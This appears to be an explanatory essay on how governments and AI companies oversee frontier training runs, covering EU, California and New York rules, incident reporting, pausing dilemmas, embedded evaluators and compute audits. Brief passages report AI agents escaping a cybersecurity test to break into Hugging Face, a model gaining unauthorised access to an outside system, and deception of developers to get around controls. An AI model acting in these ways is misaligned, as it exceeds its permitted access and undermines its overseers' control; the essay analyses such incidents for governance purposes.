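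Suppose a company plans to train a model with 700 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, starting on April 1. By the 6ND rule, training needs 6 × (7 × 10¹¹) × (1.4 × 10¹³), or 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost six times the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, but an error that size would not bring this estimate below the threshold. If the company settles the plan and sets aside the chips on March 2, it must notify the Commission by March 16, 16 days before training starts. If it does so on March 25, it has until April 8, a week after training starts.

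A smaller run can cross the threshold later if the company adds more training. A company training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would expect to use 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would not have to notify anyone. If it later decides to spend another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Its two weeks to notify start when it knows the total will cross the threshold, which may be well before the extra training begins.

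Frontier developers are unlikely to doubt that a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would do so in about three days.

In the notice, the company reports its compute estimate, to two significant figures, and how it made it. It has to give more detail, such as forecast benchmark scores, only if it wants to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could also share details such as the expected start and end dates and how much biological sequence data they plan to use. Those details would give officials a better idea of what might go wrong.

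The EU gets better information from companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but following it is the standard way to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

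Signatories must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. In it, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full text, so European officials may hold risk forecasts that the public has never seen. These forecasts give dates but need not mention any particular training run. In the first example above, the framework could arrive as late as April 13, 12 days after training began.

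California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they don't have to report each new run.

The US federal government once asked for more. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report ongoing or planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would include runs planned for the next six months, so officials could have heard about a run months before it began, much earlier than the AI Act requires.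 The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Sixteen companies had also made voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. They agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below thresholds they had set themselves. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, some details that were too sensitive to publish. But the companies decide what is appropriate to share, and no government can enforce the promises.

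### During a run

The Code of Practice has the clearest rule about continuing development. Signatories must run simple tests at chosen points in a model's development, for example after a certain amount of time or compute. They may "only proceed with the development" if they determine that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again before continuing.

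On paper, this commitment is stricter than some signatories' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a general rule for stopping training, but by signing the code the company has promised not to continue if the risks are unacceptable. The promise is weaker in practice because each company sets its own risk tiers and decides whether it has stayed within them. The code also requires a full assessment only before release, so a company may have only a few automated tests to go on when it judges a run halfway through.

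The code makes named parts of management responsible for these judgments. A company meets this requirement if it divides the work as follows:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- At least one other executive, who doesn't run research or products, monitors and supports that work.
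- An internal audit function or its equivalent, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the system works.

Top management must also make sure these people have enough staff, money, information and compute. A rule like that might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which struggled to get the chips it had been promised. But the code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto.

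The White House is now asking for similar arrangements. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Several of these companies already have safety teams, so the auditors are likely to be the bigger change. Their value will depend on whether the January standards let them examine training as well as release.

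### Before internal use

California is unusual in asking about models that only a company's own staff can use. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their models internally (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

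Companies don't have to send the summaries before their staff start using a model. A company that reports quarterly could use a model for almost three months before telling California about its risks, which would be long enough for the model to help train its successor.

The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment explicitly. The European Commission treats internal use like a release if a company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Using a model to write code for a company's products might qualify. That case is harder to make for a model that only does research on future models, though this is one of the most worrying uses. Pistillo argues that the Act covers models in internal use unless the company developed and deployed them solely for scientific research.

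### Before release

A company that follows the code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it gives the Office an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The report contains the test results and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It also covers how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ.

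The company must also explain how it decided to proceed with development. The AI Office may therefore know who makes these decisions even at companies such as Google, where the public doesn't. A Model Report comes too late to affect the training run that produced the model, but officials could use it to ask about the next run.

In California, developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe outside evaluators' role in them. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, roughly the cost of two hours of a large training run.

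New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature's original bill would also have barred companies from releasing, though not from training, a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendments removed that ban.

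### After an incident

Companies have to report serious incidents even if the model involved is unreleased, though the laws define such incidents differently.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by a model or the theft of its weights | 5 days |
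| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

OpenAI made the Hugging Face break-in public two days after discovering it. EU officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to a news story on Euronext. If so, OpenAI told them within two days, which is inside the code's five-day limit.

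It's less clear that the break-in was a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to bring out this behaviour. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion applied.

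All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore have less to report.

Employees can fill some of that gap. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least every three months. This gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive, something OpenAI's board lacked in 2023.

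An engineer who works on pretraining and has no safety duties may not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York relies on its general law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower rules to cover breaches of the AI Act.

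Officials may also have few ways besides whistleblowers to learn of a training run that a company failed to declare. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters as ways to verify training runs.

### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

The summer's incidents were the first real test of whether the AI Act covers what happens inside a lab. By early September, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed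 over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers both cases, because the models were being tested when they attacked outside systems. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the models reached real companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves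 its controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

The European Commission could also argue from its own guidelines, which treat everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, with a lifecycle that begins when that run starts. On this reading, the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 occurred during the lifecycle of a model that Anthropic released the following month. The Commission could then ask whether Anthropic had assessed and reduced that model's risks during development. This argument seems stronger than treating an escape from a test as a release, but the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

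Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI discovered the break-in. The Commission may therefore also have to show that any failure continued after August 2.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court agrees, developers will have a strong financial reason to make training and testing safer, even where no law specifies how.

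### Can any government forbid a run?

No authority in the EU or the US is known to have a specific legal power to forbid a frontier training run before it starts. The EU comes closest. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require measures to reduce risk and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These powers do not include licensing training runs. Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

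The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, but lawyers disagree about its power over release. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The Commission lists recalling a model among the measures it can request, so both descriptions are partly right.

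The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $25 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's rate in the first half of 2026, that is about $750 million. This is substantial, but less than the estimated $1 billion cost of one frontier run. A company that believed the run would put it ahead of its rivals might decide to pay the fine.

Governments have indirect ways to prevent training. They can refuse permits for data centres or, as the US does with China, restrict exports of chips. These measures limit how much compute a company has but don't single out a dangerous run. A court could also order a company to stop a dangerous practice, though no court is known to have halted a frontier training run. The Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese company's training run informally.

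The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the US government an explicit power of this kind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

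A ban based on what a model can do would be hard to apply before training, because nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a run will produce. Officials could instead set a compute limit, which they could check in advance, but it would stop some harmless runs and miss dangerous models that need less compute. They could also let runs start and require developers to stop if tests of a checkpoint revealed a forbidden ability. Officials would then need access to the checkpoints and enough expertise to test them, or have to rely on the developer's own results.

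## Can a company hold back while its rivals continue?

A company can hold back alone, and Anthropic is doing so on a small scale. In November 2026 it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Whether such a delay makes the world safer depends largely on how closely rivals follow the company and how much they copy from it. No EU or US authority is known to have the power to forbid a training run, so each company decides for itself. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for common rules to slow everyone down, but their companies haven't agreed on any.

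### A worked example

Suppose companies A and B are each ready to train a model at a new level of ability. Each can train now or wait six months to improve its safeguards. Waiting lowers the chance that its run causes a catastrophe from 4% to 1%. For simplicity, we add the two companies' risks.

A company that trains while the other waits takes the whole market, worth 10 points. If both make the same choice, they get 5 points each. If there is a catastrophe, each company loses 50 points, whoever caused it.

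| | B trains now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains now** | A gets 1, B gets 1; total risk 8% | A gets 7.5, B gets −2.5; total risk 5% |
| **A waits** | A gets −2.5, B gets 7.5; total risk 5% | A gets 4, B gets 4; total risk 2% |

When both train, for example, each gets 5 points minus 8% of 50, which leaves 1. Whatever B does, A does better by training, and the same is true for B. So both train and get 1 point each, although they would have got 4 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

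The dilemma disappears if the companies care enough about a catastrophe. A gains 5 points by training now instead of waiting, but adds 3 percentage points of risk. It would wait whatever B does if it counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than about 167 points (5 ÷ 0.03). But most of the harm from a real catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait too rarely.

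In this version, A lowers the total risk from 8% to 5% by waiting, even though B continues, because each run brings its own danger, such as a model escaping during training. Other dangers might arise only once, when some company first reaches the new level, for instance by building AI that improves itself without human help. Suppose the only risk is of this second kind, and it is 4% whichever company gets there first. If A waits, B gets there first and the risk is still 4%, so A has changed only who leads. If B is more careless and its risk is 6%, A raises the risk from 4% to 6% by waiting.

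A might still give the world some time by waiting. If B is a year behind, A's six-month wait delays the new level by the full six months. If B is only one month behind, it overtakes A after a month, so the delay is only one month.

Copying changes this result. Suppose B is one month behind and half its speed comes from copying A's methods and models. Once A stops and B has nothing new to copy, B closes the gap at half speed, which takes two months. If three quarters of its speed comes from copying, closing the gap takes four months. A leader can therefore slow its closest rivals by stopping if they rely heavily on copying it.

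Dario Amodei writes that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But some of the Chinese companies' progress depends on American work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a US slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

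### The case for continuing

Amodei argues for staying in the race because a careful company can improve the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

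RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives illustrative numbers for the argument. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. These numbers leave out the possibility that stopping persuades others to slow down. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of leading to that slowdown.

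That is a high bar, but it depends heavily on the gap between 80% and 60%. If the rival were as careful as Anthropic, even a small chance of a joint slowdown would justify stopping. The case for continuing therefore depends on whether the company is right to believe it is safer than its rivals, and the people running a company are poorly placed to judge that.

The race to the top also doesn't require Anthropic to be first, since Amodei acknowledges that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a poor trade if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Amodei's argument is a good reason for Anthropic to remain a serious competitor, but a weaker reason to start every training run as early as possible.

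### The case for stopping alone

A company that stops avoids the dangers of its own training run and gives its imitators less to copy. It also gives other companies and governments a reason to take its warnings seriously, since it is hard to persuade people that a technology might kill them while building it as fast as possible.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) addresses a version of this argument that concerns individual employees. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that employees who think their company is recklessly building a world-ending technology should leave at once and warn the public. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it and wants to keep open a "plan C", in which careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, spend their lead making it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. The essay argues that this amounts to the same plan as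 an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people speed up on the assumption that they are the good side.

Some evidence suggests that companies follow each other's example. Sam Altman matched Amodei's September promise to let in outside evaluators, although OpenAI has so far delivered less than he promised. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 and still released a new model in November, so a pause of a few weeks needn't ruin a company. But nobody has tested what happens when a leading developer stops for a year, and the longer the pause, the more likely it is that a rival takes its place.

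### The case for slowing down together

In the example, both companies do better if both wait, but each has to trust the other not to train in secret. Employees of frontier companies asked for help with this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to stop a particular training run or delay a release.

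The number of signatories grew from over 1,000 in July to 1,386 by September. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, who can all influence what their companies train. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI stopped some training that summer, so his claim is too strong for short pauses, but it may well be right about long ones. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

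Waiting is useful only if people can use the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing on his own behalf, distinguishes three abilities: making AI safe, measuring its risk, and holding development back. A company needs the third more if it lacks the first two.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was also worried by the break-in at Hugging Face, and wrote that within 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

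Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would finally seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

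Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei is too optimistic about how much a domestic slowdown can achieve. In his view, making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

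### What Anthropic has promised

Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, from November to January, in his second essay, published on November 30. He said it would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the new model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. This is the clearest known case of a company postponing pretraining for safety reasons. Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

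Anthropic will also experiment with a waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. The wait restricts one internal use of a finished model and doesn't affect when the company can release it.

The 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay to pretraining. In Lifland's forecasting model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the delayed run can use the improvements. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. These are median estimates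 from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Amodei recommends much stricter rules for everyone. He wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He would also let the government block any training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

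He would also require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model. Anthropic's own policy doesn't require a Risk Report before a run, and in February the company dropped its general commitment to pause. Anthropic could adopt the rule now. A risk assessment takes time but wouldn't by itself give rivals much of a lead, so competition is a weak reason to wait for a law.

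### What OpenAI has promised

In their proposal the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to commit to this. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

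Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's commitment therefore has no test that would require it to stop.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also published OpenAI's scores, although these help competitors see where the company stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code, which means it typically assigned the right token a probability of about 37%.

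Companies can forecast perplexity fairly well before a training run starts, which is a large advantage when deciding whether to train a model. A limit on predicted perplexity could therefore apply before the run, when nobody can test the model's dangerous abilities. Perplexity also reflects better methods, not just extra hardware. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee who uses the name Tenobrus doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure, but calls it much better than compute alone because it captures both.

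But a perplexity score doesn't show which skills a model has, and a score taken after pretraining doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Other companies can't test their models on OpenAI's private code either. A shared limit would need a common set of text that none of the models had been trained on, and a common unit, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity can't measure.

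| Company | What it has done or promised | What it recommends for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least six weeks' delay to its next pretraining run; an experimental 14-day wait before new models help make others more capable; evaluators with employee-like access | A 60- to 90-day wait; a risk assessment at the start of each frontier run; government power to block training |
| OpenAI | Agreements with four outside assessors; published perplexity scores; a promise not to build superintelligence at the cost of human control | Shared limits on capability; evidence of adequate safeguards before each step; perplexity as a common measure |

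Anthropic hopes to formalise its new measures over time. Its current safety framework dates from July, so management could presumably drop the delay or the 14-day wait without changing the framework.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk directly to staff. They could tell the board or the public that a company had ignored a warning halfway through a training run, but they don't decide whether the run continues.

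Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also need to see how a company uses its models internally and responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this work because it later became one of OpenAI's assessors, but its point about timing is correct.

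METR's staff began working with this access at Anthropic in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

The main objection to these arrangements is that the companies enforce them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to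 Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Another problem is that the industry has no settled way to fund evaluators independently. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the principle that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI.

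Embedded evaluators are still valuable, because METR's reviews have revealed weaknesses that Anthropic's public reports did not. A law could answer much of Gyges's objection by guaranteeing access and funding evaluators through a levy on the industry. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors act for a regulator that can impose penalties. Without that backing, an evaluator can inform a decision but can't prevent it.

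### Audited disclosure of compute

A company that announces a pause can move the same chips to another project. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now be doing later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently rule this out.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check how a company uses its compute. The company would log every job on its chips, with the type of work, the user and the hours used. People and AI systems would then classify each job by whether it helped make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In their example, 64% of compute goes to making models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and 4% to other research, including safety.

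Once the figures were reliable, companies or governments could limit the share of compute used for capabilities. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. The company in the example would have to move more than three quarters of its capabilities compute to other work, though it could earn money by using much of that compute to serve customers. A company could start disclosing voluntarily, but only a law could make its rivals do the same.

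The line between safety and capabilities work is hard to define. Research on how to control a model may also make it more useful, and a company could label capabilities work as safety. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, though they admit there are many difficult cases. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company would then have little reason to label valuable capabilities research as safety, because its rivals could read it.

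### Safety arguments before each step

OpenAI's proposed limits and Amodei's proposed law would both require a company to show that it is ready before it builds a more capable model. The company would present evidence about the model's expected abilities and the safeguards in place, and an independent body would accept or reject its argument. A government agency could enforce this by refusing permission for the training run.

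Lifland and colleagues describe a version in which outside assessors estimate the risk and the government sets a maximum, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. That limit would still permit a large risk, because 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year for a single company.

Cotra objects that there is no settled way yet to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can't verify a claim if experts disagree about what would count as evidence for it. Lifland and colleagues add that a system based on subjective judgment is vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. If officials had to accept or reject a precise number, they might pick the assessor whose estimate they liked.

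Whoever decides will have to rely on uncertain judgments, and at present the companies decide. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block training despite these problems, because that is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Regulators could also begin with things that are easier to check, such as whether the weights are secure, whether training stays under a compute cap and whether monitoring covers every run. Cotra proposes that companies publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can develop the missing standards.

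### A delay paid for in advance

Under Sharma's proposal, the chief financial officer would work out what a 90-day delay would do to computing bills, obligations to customers, cash and staff pay before approving a launch. The board would also decide in advance who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can overrule it. Anyone who overruled a pause would have to record their reasons first, and people who bypassed the rules would face consequences.

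Sharma wrote this about releases, but a board could apply it to a training run. It would fill a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no procedure for a dispute between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board would enforce the rules, and investors and large customers could refuse to do business with a company without them.

Money is often not the main obstacle to a delay. Anthropic has enough cash to cover far more than 90 days of its payment commitments, but cash can't recover the lost time if a rival uses those three months to take the lead. A funded delay doesn't solve that problem, but it does stop executives from claiming halfway through a dispute that the company can't afford to wait, and it would make it easier to join a common slowdown at short notice. Sharma presents the 90 days as a stress test rather than a universal standard, so a board might need to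 plan for longer if its safeguards take longer to build.
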